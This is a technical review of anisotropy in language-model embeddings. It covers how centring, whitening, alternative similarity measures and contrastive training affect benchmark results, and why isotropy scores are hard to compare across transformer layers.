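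A linear classifier scores a vector as $w \cdot x + b$, with trained weights $w$ and a trained constant $b$. If every vector moves by $c$, a new constant $b - w \cdot c$ restores all the scores:

$$w \cdot (x + c) + (b - w \cdot c) = w \cdot x + b$$

The classifier can also undo a stretch. If an invertible matrix $M$ transforms every vector, the weights $(M^{-1})^{\top} w$ give the original scores. So neither an offset nor uneven variance limits what a linear layer can express, but either can affect what it learns, because training often penalises large weights and stops after a limited number of steps, which favours directions with large variance.

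### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean of a reference corpus from every vector, which removes the offset but not the uneven variance. Whitening also rescales the principal components to equal variance:

$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2} D^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

The columns of $D$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances. After whitening, the IsoScore of the reference corpus is 1. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied whitening to the sentence vectors of models such as BERT in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports its effect on seven datasets of rated sentence pairs. BERT's average score rose from 62.97 to 67.77, and that of MiniLM, a small general language model, rose from 55.30 to 66.51. On one dataset, SICK, BERT's score fell from 63.75 to 60.43.

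Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those along which the vectors hardly vary. If a component has a hundredth of the first component's variance, whitening scales it up tenfold relative to the first. This helps when the leading components carry little meaning and hurts when the low-variance ones are mostly noise.

Whitening also needs many more vectors than dimensions. If the covariance comes from $n$ vectors in $n - 1$ or more dimensions, exact whitening generally gives every pair of those vectors the cosine $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the texts mean.

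Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, tested such corrections on sentences in different languages. They compared two multilingual language models, XLM-R and mBERT, with a multilingual Sentence-BERT model made by training XLM-R further on translated sentences. Their main task, Tatoeba, was to find the English translation of each of 1,000 sentences in 36 languages by cosine similarity. Each sentence vector was the average of the hidden states from layer 8.

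Two random sentences in XLM-R had a mean cosine of 0.92, and a single outlier dimension contributed 0.77 of it. Setting that coordinate to zero raised accuracy from 50.35% to 52.99%. Setting 18 large coordinates to zero raised it to 60.09%. Whitening and the removal of each cluster's dominant directions, the method of Rajaee and Pilehvar, did more:

| Model | Mean cosine | Accuracy, unchanged | Directions removed per cluster | Whitened |
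|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.35 | 69.01 | 70.03 |
| mBERT | 0.73 | 37.53 | 45.79 | 45.14 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.35 | 85.17 | 86.36 | 87.35 |

XLM-R gained almost 20 points, while the model already trained on sentence similarity gained one or two. On each of four sets of rated sentence pairs, both corrections raised XLM-R's correlation with the ratings and lowered the trained model's. On Arabic–English pairs, whitening raised XLM-R's correlation from 0.114 to 0.355 and lowered the trained model's from 0.772 to 0.745.

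Corrected XLM-R vectors still scored about 15 points lower than the uncorrected Sentence-BERT vectors on Tatoeba, so anisotropy explains only part of the gap. Hämmerl and colleagues point to a second cause, misalignment between languages. In a plot of XLM-R's vectors, Arabic sentences and their English translations occupied almost separate regions.

They fitted the corrections to the test sentences, which a search engine could not do for a single new query. The rated sets are also small, with 250 pairs each. If they whitened each set separately, each had fewer sentences than dimensions, so the scores depend on how the calculation handled components with no variance.

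### When another measure beats cosine

Another remedy is to leave the vectors unchanged and use a different similarity measure. Parupudi scored sentence pairs with nineteen parameter-free similarity measures and grouped the nineteen models by the share of variance in their most variable coordinate. That share was above 1% in nine models and below 1% in ten.

| | Nine models above 1% | Ten models below 1% |
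|---|---|---|
| Cosine's rank correlation with human labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative measure | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Change in cosine's score after removing ten leading components | +0.093 | −0.014 |

The most successful alternative compares only the ranks of the coordinates within each vector, so a huge outlier coordinate counts just as the largest rank. It gained 0.053 on the nine models. Manhattan distance, which sums absolute differences and so gives large ones less weight than Euclidean distance does, gained 0.028.

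The top coordinate's share of the variance predicted the gain with a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, which had by far the largest gain. The correlation was 0.69 for the mean cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore. E5-large shows why the mean cosine is a worse predictor. It has a high mean cosine but no dominant coordinate, and its offset mostly narrows the range of scores. It is among the models for which cosine was as good as any alternative.

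To test whether dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed ten random directions instead of the ten leading components. This reduced the advantage of the alternatives on the nine models only from 0.055 to 0.049, whereas removing the leading components cut it by 87%. Parupudi notes that this does not prove causation, because the leading components may also contain other information.

Removing ten components helped the nine models more than switching the similarity measure did. Removal also does not depend on the choice of axes, whereas a measure based on coordinate ranks could lose its advantage after a rotation. The results come from short, mostly English texts, so they may not hold for long documents.

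### Contrastive training

Most current text embedding models are less anisotropic than the language models they come from because developers train them with a contrastive loss. For a text $x$ and a matching text $x^+$, such as a paraphrase, a common form is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(x, x^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(x, x_j)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over $x^+$ and the unrelated texts in the same training batch, and $\tau$ is a small constant called the temperature. Lowering the loss pulls matching texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. *SimCSE* (2021) shows that pushing unrelated texts apart flattens the singular values of the sentence vectors, which spreads their variance more evenly. Four sentence transformers that Parupudi measured had mean cosines of at most 0.051 and IsoScores from 0.16 to 0.39, while BERT had a mean cosine of 0.549 and an IsoScore of 0.064.

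Contrastive training does not have to remove the offset. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the fraction in the loss unchanged, so an offset raises the loss only by narrowing the range of available cosines. With a small $\tau$, a narrow range is enough to separate matching from unrelated texts, which may be why E5-large kept such a high mean cosine.

Greater isotropy does not explain why these models are good at similarity either. *DiffCSE* (2022) compares three sets of BERT sentence vectors on the STS Benchmark. Alignment measures the distance between matching sentences, and uniformity falls as the vectors spread out.

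| Sentence vectors | Alignment | Uniformity | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged hidden states | 0.172 | −1.468 | 56.70 |
| *SimCSE* | 0.177 | −2.313 | 76.16 |
| *DiffCSE* | 0.097 | −1.438 | 78.49 |

*SimCSE* improved on BERT by spreading the vectors out. *DiffCSE* scored higher still by bringing matching sentences closer together, although its vectors were no more spread out than BERT's.

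Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, looked for offsets in 38 embedding models. They embedded 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with each model and averaged the vectors, nearly all of which have length 1. The length of the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.86 across models, which corresponds to mean cosines between sentences of about 0.04 to 0.74. The sample overstates how common large offsets are, because they deliberately added models with large ones.

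They then removed the component of each vector along the mean direction, rescaled the result to length 1 and ran MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark. Classification improved clearly in 29 of the 38 models and worsened clearly in none. Retrieval also improved on average, but five models from one family accounted for about 80% of the total effect. In a separate test of five models, the gains over all tasks were small, and whitening lowered every score:

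| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | Centred, not rescaled | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.07 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.04 | −1.79 |
| Nomic | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.01 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.64 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. The last model is a sentence transformer built on the language model MiniLM, which gained 11 points from whitening before it was trained for similarity. The two results come from different benchmarks, but together with those of Hämmerl and colleagues, they suggest that whitening mainly helps models without similarity training.

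Centring without rescaling had almost no effect. For E5-large-instruct, it gained 0.07 points, compared with 0.59 for centring followed by rescaling. Cosine ignores length, so rescaling centred vectors cannot change the result on any task scored by cosine. The difference must come from tasks that use something else, such as the classification tasks, in which the benchmark trains a simple classifier on the vectors. That classifier can compensate for centring. Rescaling, however, nearly doubles the deviations from the mean, whose typical length is $\sqrt{1 - 0.85^2}$, or 0.53, and a classifier that penalises large weights can fit larger inputs more closely. If this explanation, which Ren and colleagues did not test, is right, some of the gain comes from the size of the inputs and not from removing the offset.

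### Clustering documents

Clustering uses no trained layer, but whether a shared offset affects it depends on the algorithm. K-means uses Euclidean distance, so the offset cannot affect it. Spherical k-means groups vectors by cosine similarity, and the offset can therefore change its clusters.

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, ran both clustering algorithms on five document collections with 3 to 14 known topics. They took vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, using either the last layer or the average of all layers. They tested these vectors unchanged, reduced to ten principal components, reduced this way and then whitened, and reduced to ten dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep each point near its original neighbours. For each of the 80 resulting combinations, they compared the clusters with the known topics and measured isotropy by mean cosine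 and by two scores based on the partition function.

Isotropy correlated only weakly with clustering quality, with all correlations between −0.15 and 0.07. Whitening produced the most isotropic vectors, and these clustered better than the unchanged vectors. UMAP usually lowered isotropy but produced even better clusters. In one example, the unchanged vectors had an isotropy of 0.5 and a clustering score of 0.2. One transformation raised isotropy to 0.88 and the clustering score to 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised the clustering score to 0.73.

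These results are good evidence against a general rule that more isotropic vectors cluster better, but they are weaker evidence that anisotropy is harmless. The correlations pool five collections that differ in difficulty, which could hide a relationship within individual collections. UMAP also places points only relative to one another, so the origin of its map is arbitrary, and so is any mean cosine measured from that origin.

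### Fine-tuning and language modelling

Making the vectors more isotropic has brought little benefit when training can adjust the layers above them or the whole model. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods. Cosine regularisation penalises high cosines between output embeddings. Spectrum control pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly falling curve. The third method trains a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps the model's vectors to a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

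Isotropy calibration did little to help BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT when they were fine-tuned on the GLUE benchmark, with three runs of every setting. Only two of 100 comparisons with the uncalibrated models showed a significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce. Spectrum control, one of the calibration methods, made results much worse on some tasks. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, it caused all three models to give the same answer for every sentence.

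For translation, they fine-tuned M-BART, a multilingual model. On English to Romanian, spectrum control raised its isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 26.15 to 22.94. On German to English, BLEU fell from 22.81 to 16.27. Cosine regularisation left both isotropy and BLEU almost unchanged, as did the flow in a smaller test, though the flow took about ten times as long to train.

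Ding and colleagues see these results as support for the view of Cai and colleagues that transformers already benefit from local isotropy. Their experiments do not distinguish this from the simpler explanation that fine-tuning can compensate for an offset. The experiments are also a limited test of isotropy itself, because in translation only spectrum control changed the isotropy score noticeably. That method forces the singular values onto a prescribed curve, which may do harm for other reasons.

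Next-token prediction also ends in a trained layer, the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, asked whether the geometry of this matrix predicts how well a model performs. They trained 108 small models with the design of OLMo, an open language model, and varied their size, the amount of text and the training settings. Their main measure was effective rank:

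$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix. Like the participation ratio, the effective rank measures how many directions the matrix uses. Kulkarni and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value.

Models with a higher effective rank usually predicted text better, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. After fine-tuning on Python code, the effective rank did not reliably predict performance. As the training batch size increased, the effective rank rose consistently, but the loss first improved and then got worse. In the smallest models, a weak penalty on large weights gave a low effective rank and the best loss.

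The smallest Pythia models get worse late in training, which earlier work attributed to the falling rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as one of these Pythia models, except for the arrangement of the attention and feed-forward sublayers. The OLMo model neither lost rank nor got worse. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, lost much of its rank but still did not get worse, so low rank alone does not cause the decline. However, models with the lowest effective rank lost the most accuracy when their weights were stored at lower precision.

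The mean cosine of the matrix's rows largely tracked effective rank. The partition score was about 0.5 for most models but lower in those with a weak penalty on large weights. Longer vectors lower this score, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as independent of vector length. A weak penalty lets the rows grow, so the low scores may partly reflect length. The geometry of the final hidden states varied less between models than that of the matrix and did not explain the models' performance. The models had at most 75 million parameters apart from their embeddings, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

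### A claim from forecasting

Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about isotropy in *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*. They tested five transformers that forecast numerical series, such as electricity demand or exchange rates, on 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They grouped the last layer's vectors with k-means and computed the average centred cosine within clusters. They report that centred cosines closer to zero go with smaller forecasting errors, and propose the measure as a reliability check that needs no labelled data.

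The model Moirai had a centred cosine of 0.0020 and an error of 0.0061 on one retail dataset, and a centred cosine of 0.1931 and an error of 0.1255 on another. Other results in the same study show the opposite pattern, with a lower error where the centred cosine is further from zero. With 100 past values as input, the model Chronos-T5 had a centred cosine of 0.0011 and an error of 0.0793 on a seasonal series, and a centred cosine of 0.0644 and an error of 0.000009 on a linear series.

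Centred cosines of this size are also hard to interpret. With 500 past values, the seasonal series had a centred cosine of −0.00076, which any cluster of about 1,300 equally long vectors would give. Shelim and colleagues also found that a single principal component accounted for at least 80% of the variance in every layer of Chronos-Bolt, a related model with 512 dimensions. That is far from variance isotropy, yet they describe the models as performing well.

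The comparisons also don't separate the effect of isotropy from the difficulty of the data. In one experiment, Shelim and colleagues added random noise to the series, and both the centred cosines and the errors moved further from zero. Noise makes a series harder to predict whatever the model's vectors look like, so the errors could have grown even if isotropy had no effect on the forecasts.

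## Why scores from different layers are hard to compare

Researchers often plot an isotropy score for a transformer's hidden states against layer depth to find where the model represents meaning or settles on an answer. These plots differ on which layers are most anisotropic, even for the same model. Different scores measure different properties, and vector length, outlier dimensions and normalisation also change from layer to layer. A score can therefore rise or fall between two layers for reasons that have little to do with what the vectors encode.

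### Profiles of the same models

Ethayarajh plotted the mean cosine similarity between random words. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT also became more anisotropic with depth, but its eleventh layer was much more anisotropic than its twelfth.

Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted the partition score instead. GPT-2's score kept falling through the upper layers, which fits the rising cosine similarity. RoBERTa's score fell and then recovered enough that its last layer was the most isotropic apart from the input layer.

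Razzhigaev and colleagues measured anisotropy as the first principal component's share of the variance after centring. In models that predict the next token, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, this share followed a bell-shaped curve across layers, peaking in the middle. It was fairly constant across the layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Study | Score | Text | Most anisotropic layers in next-token models |
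|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh | Mean cosine | Sentence pairs | Last layer of GPT-2 |
| Rajaee and Pilehvar | Partition score | Sentence pairs | Upper layers of GPT-2 |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | First-component share, centred | English Wikipedia | Middle layers |
| Holmström and colleagues | Mean cosine | Ten languages | Middle layers of 21 newer models |

GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its final layers when measured by mean cosine, and in its middle layers when measured by variance. Both results can be correct, because the mean of the embeddings can move farther from the origin in the same layers where the variance around it becomes more even across directions. The two mean-cosine studies also disagree, but they tested different models. In most of the newer models, the mean cosine drops sharply just before the output.

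A profile also depends on how long the model has been trained. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured checkpoints of Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B and found that the first component's share grew at all internal layers before levelling off. The intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose early in training and fell later.

The correlation between an anisotropy score and a property outside the model can even change sign between layers. For 30 languages in nine models, Meyer and Buys correlated each language's mean cosine with the amount of web text available in that language. In Gemma 3 4B, the rank correlation was 0.80 a quarter of the way through the network and −0.75 halfway through, so languages with more web text tended to have more anisotropic vectors at the first depth and less anisotropic vectors at the second.

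### Baselines that differ by layer

Raw cosines from different layers are not comparable, so Ethayarajh subtracted a separate baseline in each layer. After this adjustment, the similarity between uses of the same word fell with depth in all three models, and GPT-2's last layer seemed almost as context-specific as possible.

Subtracting the baseline does not make the layers fully comparable. If random words have a mean cosine of $b$, the adjusted similarity cannot exceed $1 - b$, so the result for GPT-2's last layer follows largely from its baseline. A fall between layers 2 and 8 would be better evidence, because the baseline hardly changes between those layers.

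Dividing by the available range removes this limit:

$$\frac{\overline{\cos}_{\text{word}} - b}{1 - b}$$

Suppose a word's uses have an average cosine of 0.80 in a layer with a baseline of 0.60, and 0.995 in a layer with a baseline of 0.99. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.20 and 0.005, which suggests a fortyfold drop. Dividing each difference by one minus its baseline gives 0.50 in both layers. For vectors of similar length, this ratio is approximately the average cosine after subtracting the layer's mean vector from each embedding.

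### Middle layers and embedding tasks

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers by how useful their vectors are. They tested text embeddings from every layer of BERT, several next-token models and Mamba on 32 English tasks from the MTEB benchmark, including classification, clustering, reranking and rating sentence similarity. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

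When a model's best score comes from an earlier layer, that alone is weak evidence that the layer is better than the last one. If the scores of a model's 24 layers differed only by noise, the best score would still come from an earlier layer 23 times out of 24. An average gain of 16% over many tasks is too large for noise to explain, but a gain of 2% might partly come from choosing the best layer after seeing the results.

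Skean and colleagues also measured how the token vectors of each text spread out. They put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$, took the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^{\top}$ and computed their entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is high when the vectors spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia-410M it dipped in the middle layers. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Pythia's lower-entropy layers tended to do better on the tasks, so if entropy is read as isotropy, the more anisotropic layers tended to be more useful.

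But the formula has no centring step, so the entropy depends on the offset as well as the spread. For a text of 100 tokens whose deviations from the mean spread evenly over 99 directions, the entropy is 2.99 if the offset accounts for half of the average squared length and 0.78 if it accounts for 90%. With centring, it would be 4.60 in both cases. Machina and Mercer found high mean cosines in the middle layers of larger Pythia models, so a growing offset may cause much of the dip. Repeating the measurement on centred vectors would show whether it does.

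A second weakness of the link between entropy and performance is that both change smoothly with depth, and any quantity that dips in the middle layers correlates with any quantity that peaks there. The theory in the same paper does not explain the link either. The paper proves that entropy limits how much information a vector can carry about its text, so high entropy permits good representations but does not guarantee them, and low entropy should not help.

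In a less ambiguous test, Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions fine-tuned to produce text embeddings. Both fine-tuned versions were better than the original at giving similar vectors to a text and a copy with typing errors. The version trained without labelled data had higher entropy than the original, while the version with an additional supervised stage had lower entropy. A rise or fall in entropy therefore does not show whether a model has improved.

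### Isotropy cliffs

*Isotropy Cliffs* links a drop in isotropy between two adjacent layers to better answers. The researchers tested five open models on multiple-choice questions from four sets: ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, Head-QA and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used four prompt layouts and put zero, two or four solved examples before each question, for 48 combinations per model. At every layer, they computed the IsoScore over thousands of questions from the hidden state of each prompt's last token, which the model uses to produce its answer.

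The IsoScore rose from about 0.004 in early layers to about 0.012 in the middle, then fell sharply from one layer to the next. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, these scores correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50, so the vectors are far from isotropic even at the peak.

Where the IsoScore dropped, the vectors separated into clusters that matched the answer letters. The table gives the adjusted Rand index between k-means clusters and the correct answers on ARC-Easy. The last column gives the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the change in the logarithm of its IsoScore. A negative value means that models with larger drops tend to have higher accuracy.

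| Model | Layers | Agreement before | Agreement after | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 to 27 | 0.19 | 0.78 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 to 15 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 to 24 | 0.16 | 0.88 | −0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 to 17 | 0.25 | 0.62 | −0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18 to 19 | 0.31 | 0.61 | −0.92 |

Over all models the correlation was −0.84. The change in intrinsic dimension, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy.

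The IsoScore can drop once the model's answer settles on one letter. The last token's vector then mostly encodes that letter, so the vectors form four clusters. The cluster centres span only three dimensions, so tight clustering conflicts with a high IsoScore. For example, if a cloud has a participation ratio of 50 and four evenly spaced answer centres come to hold 30% of its variance in three new directions, the ratio falls to about 25. If the answer is still unsettled, the clusters stay blurred and the drop is small or absent.

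The results on MMLU-Pro fit this account. The models answered between 14% and 52% of its questions correctly, and the IsoScore rose or stayed level in 57 of 60 combinations. The overall correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between a hard set of questions and easier ones, but the correlation also appears within some sets. On OpenBookQA with one prompt layout, two solved examples raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 60.5% to 77.7%, and the change in log IsoScore went from +0.05 to −0.43. Across Qwen3-8B's twelve combinations on ARC-Easy, the rank correlation was only about 0.14, although accuracy there varied only between 92.4% and 94.0%.

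The size of the drop is not comparable between models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.3% on Head-QA with a change of −0.03, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 65.4% on OpenBookQA with a change of −0.33. The researchers also chose each pair of layers by looking for large changes in the plots, and they acknowledge having no automatic rule for choosing the pairs.

Researchers tested whether the drop in isotropy affects accuracy by trying to prevent it. They computed the ten leading principal components from 4,000 OpenBookQA questions, removed them at one layer and measured accuracy on new questions. In a second condition, they added the components instead, which lowers isotropy.

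| Model | Unchanged | Removed just before the drop | Removed just after | Added just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% |

Just after the cliff, the leading components separate the answer letters, so removing them deletes the answer. Just before it, they hold little of the answer, and removing them does much less harm. The researchers conclude that preventing the cliff disrupts the model's decision, but the loss of the answer would explain the data equally well. The isotropy score and the deleted information change together in this experiment, so it cannot show which one matters.

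The results for Qwen3-8B make the narrower reading more likely. Removing the components just after the drop more than doubled the model's mean IsoScore, from 0.019 to 0.045, but accuracy fell by only three points. The answer clusters reappeared about five layers later, presumably because the information survived elsewhere. Adding components lowered isotropy further and left accuracy almost unchanged, which supports the same reading. A better control would raise the IsoScore with an invertible rescaling, which evens out the variance without deleting any direction.

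Whatever its cause, the cliff contradicts the view that higher isotropy means better representations, because the answers to these questions are clearer in the layer with the lower isotropy score.

### Variance scaling in an image generator

Kang and colleagues worked with text tokens inside image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Each block in these transformers updates both the text vectors and the image vectors. The generators often fail on unusual prompts, such as one for an Eiffel Tower made of water. Kang and colleagues suspected that the text vectors contain the unusual meaning but lie too close together for the model to use it. They therefore spread the vectors out before each block by dividing each vector's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation, multiplying the result by a factor $\sigma$ and adding the mean back.

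When $\sigma$ was above 1, the generated images showed unusual features more clearly and attention among text tokens became stronger. The local isotropy score, computed in every block, rose when $\sigma$ was above 1 and fell when it was below 1.

If the division uses one variance for all coordinates, scaling alone cannot produce that difference, because it changes the length of every centred vector but not its direction. Refitting the clusters should not matter much, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the best k-means grouping unchanged. The best Gaussian mixture also scales with the data, unless the software adds a fixed constant to the covariances.

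If the division instead uses a separate variance for each coordinate, it changes the cosines by evening out the coordinates. That could explain a difference between scaled and original vectors, but not between two values of $\sigma$, because the division is the same for both. The differences that Kang and colleagues report between scaling up and scaling down must therefore come from later processing or the clustering.

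The global measurements also reflect later processing. Kang and colleagues report that scaling up made the text vectors more globally anisotropic. Moving vectors away from their mean lowers their mean cosine, so the increase in anisotropy must come from how the blocks process the longer deviations. For a cloud with a mean cosine of 0.5, for example, multiplying the deviations by 1.3 lowers it to about 0.37. One plausible route is normalisation. Each block rescales its input vectors, and if the deviations make up more of each vector, the rescaled tokens differ more and attention can separate them better.

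Kang and colleagues conclude that high global anisotropy is harmless because anisotropy rose while the images improved. When they subtracted the mean and removed the top 15 of 1,536 principal components, anisotropy fell sharply and the generator produced noise. This shows that the network depends on something in the mean or those components, but not that it depends on anisotropy, because the operation deletes information as well as changing the score. The removal experiment on multiple-choice questions has the same limitation.

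Scaling did not always help. Kang and colleagues defined a semantic direction as the difference between the text vectors for a prompt and those for an empty prompt. For about 75% of 500 random seeds, scaling up moved the text vectors closer to this direction. For the rest, it moved them away, and the unusual element was often missing from the image. In a larger test of 50 prompts with 100 seeds each, a score for how well the image matched the text averaged 0.45 when the vectors moved closer and 0.16 when they moved away.

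Kang and colleagues' final method therefore scales only the leading components and rotates the remaining ones towards the semantic direction. With Stable Diffusion 3, human ratings for objects with unusual properties rose from 33.3 to 85.2 out of 100. This is good evidence that the method works but not that isotropy explains it, because stretching only the leading components makes the variance less even. For example, a cloud with variance 10 in each of ten dimensions and 1 in each of a hundred others has a participation ratio of 36. Scaling its ten leading components by 1.3, the value they use, lowers the ratio to 24. They nevertheless report a higher local isotropy score after this step.

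The paper's IsoScore check is also hard to use for comparing blocks, because it uses a different number of leading components for each block. Suppose ten components have variance 1 and the next ten have variance 0.1. The score is 1 when computed from the first ten and 0.58 when computed from all twenty. Two blocks with identical vectors could therefore receive very different scores.

### What else changes between layers

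Vector length is the simplest source of spurious differences between layers. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so vector lengths can change a lot with depth, and longer vectors lower the partition score even if the shape of the embedding cloud stays the same. The steady fall in score that Rajaee and Pilehvar found in GPT-2 may be partly due to vectors getting longer.

Outlier dimensions can change which layer looks more anisotropic by mean cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's mean cosine was higher in layer 12 than in layer 11, but most of the layer 12 figure came from one coordinate. The other 767 coordinates together contributed 0.46 in layer 11 and 0.21 in layer 12, so layer 12 looks less anisotropic than layer 11 without the largest coordinate's contribution.

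Normalisation affects comparisons with the last layer most. If a profile uses the normalised state for the last layer and unnormalised states for all the others, part of the change at the end comes from reading the last state after normalisation. The pattern across layers also depends on model design. Meyer and Buys found that Gemma's mean cosine stays high through most layers and falls dramatically at the end, unlike Llama's or Qwen's. They suggest this may be because Gemma normalises both before and after each sublayer.

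For local scores, the number of clusters can also change with depth. The silhouette score may be highest with 2 clusters in one layer and 50 in another, and smaller clusters tend to lower the local isotropy score regardless of what the layers encode.

Scores also depend on which tokens the analyst uses. The multiple-choice experiments used the last token, Ethayarajh used individual words, and text embeddings often average all the tokens. Averaging keeps the offset but cancels part of the deviations, which raises the mean cosine. If single tokens have a mean cosine of 0.5, averages of ten independent tokens have a mean cosine of about 0.91. Tokens from one text are not independent, so the real increase is smaller. In a multiple-choice prompt, the last token collects information about the answer, so its clusters are weak evidence of how the same layer represents ordinary words.

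The choice of texts also affects some layers more than others. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens in Pythia-410M's input with repeats from the same text, entropy fell mainly in the middle layers. When they used random tokens from the vocabulary instead, entropy rose mainly in the first few layers. Two studies that use different texts could therefore find different patterns across the layers of the same model.

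### A protocol for comparing layers

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that studies of layers use different units of analysis, such as a probe's target, the similarity between two layers or a geometric quantity. It responds with one extraction procedure for all layers and three families of measurements on the same pairs of models and tasks. The same principle leads to a procedure for isotropy scores:

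1. Use the same texts and the same token positions at every layer. If the analysis concerns text embeddings, use the same pooling method too, and state whether the last layer includes the final normalisation.
2. Fix the cluster rule in advance. The safest choice is a grouping that does not depend on the layer, such as word senses or answer letters. If the analyst clusters each layer separately, the number of clusters and the fitting settings should stay the same, and the report should include the cluster sizes.
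3. Compute a baseline for each layer. For cosines this is the mean over random pairs, used in the ratio above. For local scores it is the value after shuffling the vectors among the clusters, together with the value for a normal cloud with the same mean and covariance.
4. Report several measures. The mean cosine describes the offset, IsoScore describes the spread, and the silhouette score describes the clusters. The largest coordinate's share of the mean cosine shows whether one outlier dimension accounts for the result. None of these changes when all the vectors in a layer become longer by the same factor. The partition score should be left out or computed after rescaling.
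5. Check the comparison against a task. To avoid rewarding chance, the analyst should choose the best layer on one group of tasks and measure its advantage on another.

The fourth step prevents the most common mistake, treating a change in one score as a change in isotropy generally. For example, Meyer and Buys found that a penalty on high cosines barely affected the IsoScore, while a penalty on uneven variance raised the IsoScore with little effect on the cosines. They applied both penalties to the final layer, and the effects were almost entirely limited to that layer.

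The results also show why the task check is necessary. In Qwen3 8B, where the cosine penalty had its largest effect on the final layer, the average score on three benchmarks in African languages was 25.3% with the penalty and 25.2% after the same training without it. Someone looking only at the layer profile would expect a much larger difference in scores.

Showing that a layer's geometry causes its performance also requires an intervention, with a control that removes the same number of random directions or, better, changes the score without deleting anything. CKA, the measure used in *Isotropy Cliffs*, can show how much the geometry differs from one layer to the next. It takes the centred dot products between all pairs of vectors within each layer and compares them across the two layers, ignoring rotation and overall scale. A drop in CKA shows where the geometry changes, but not whether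 the new arrangement is more isotropic or more useful.
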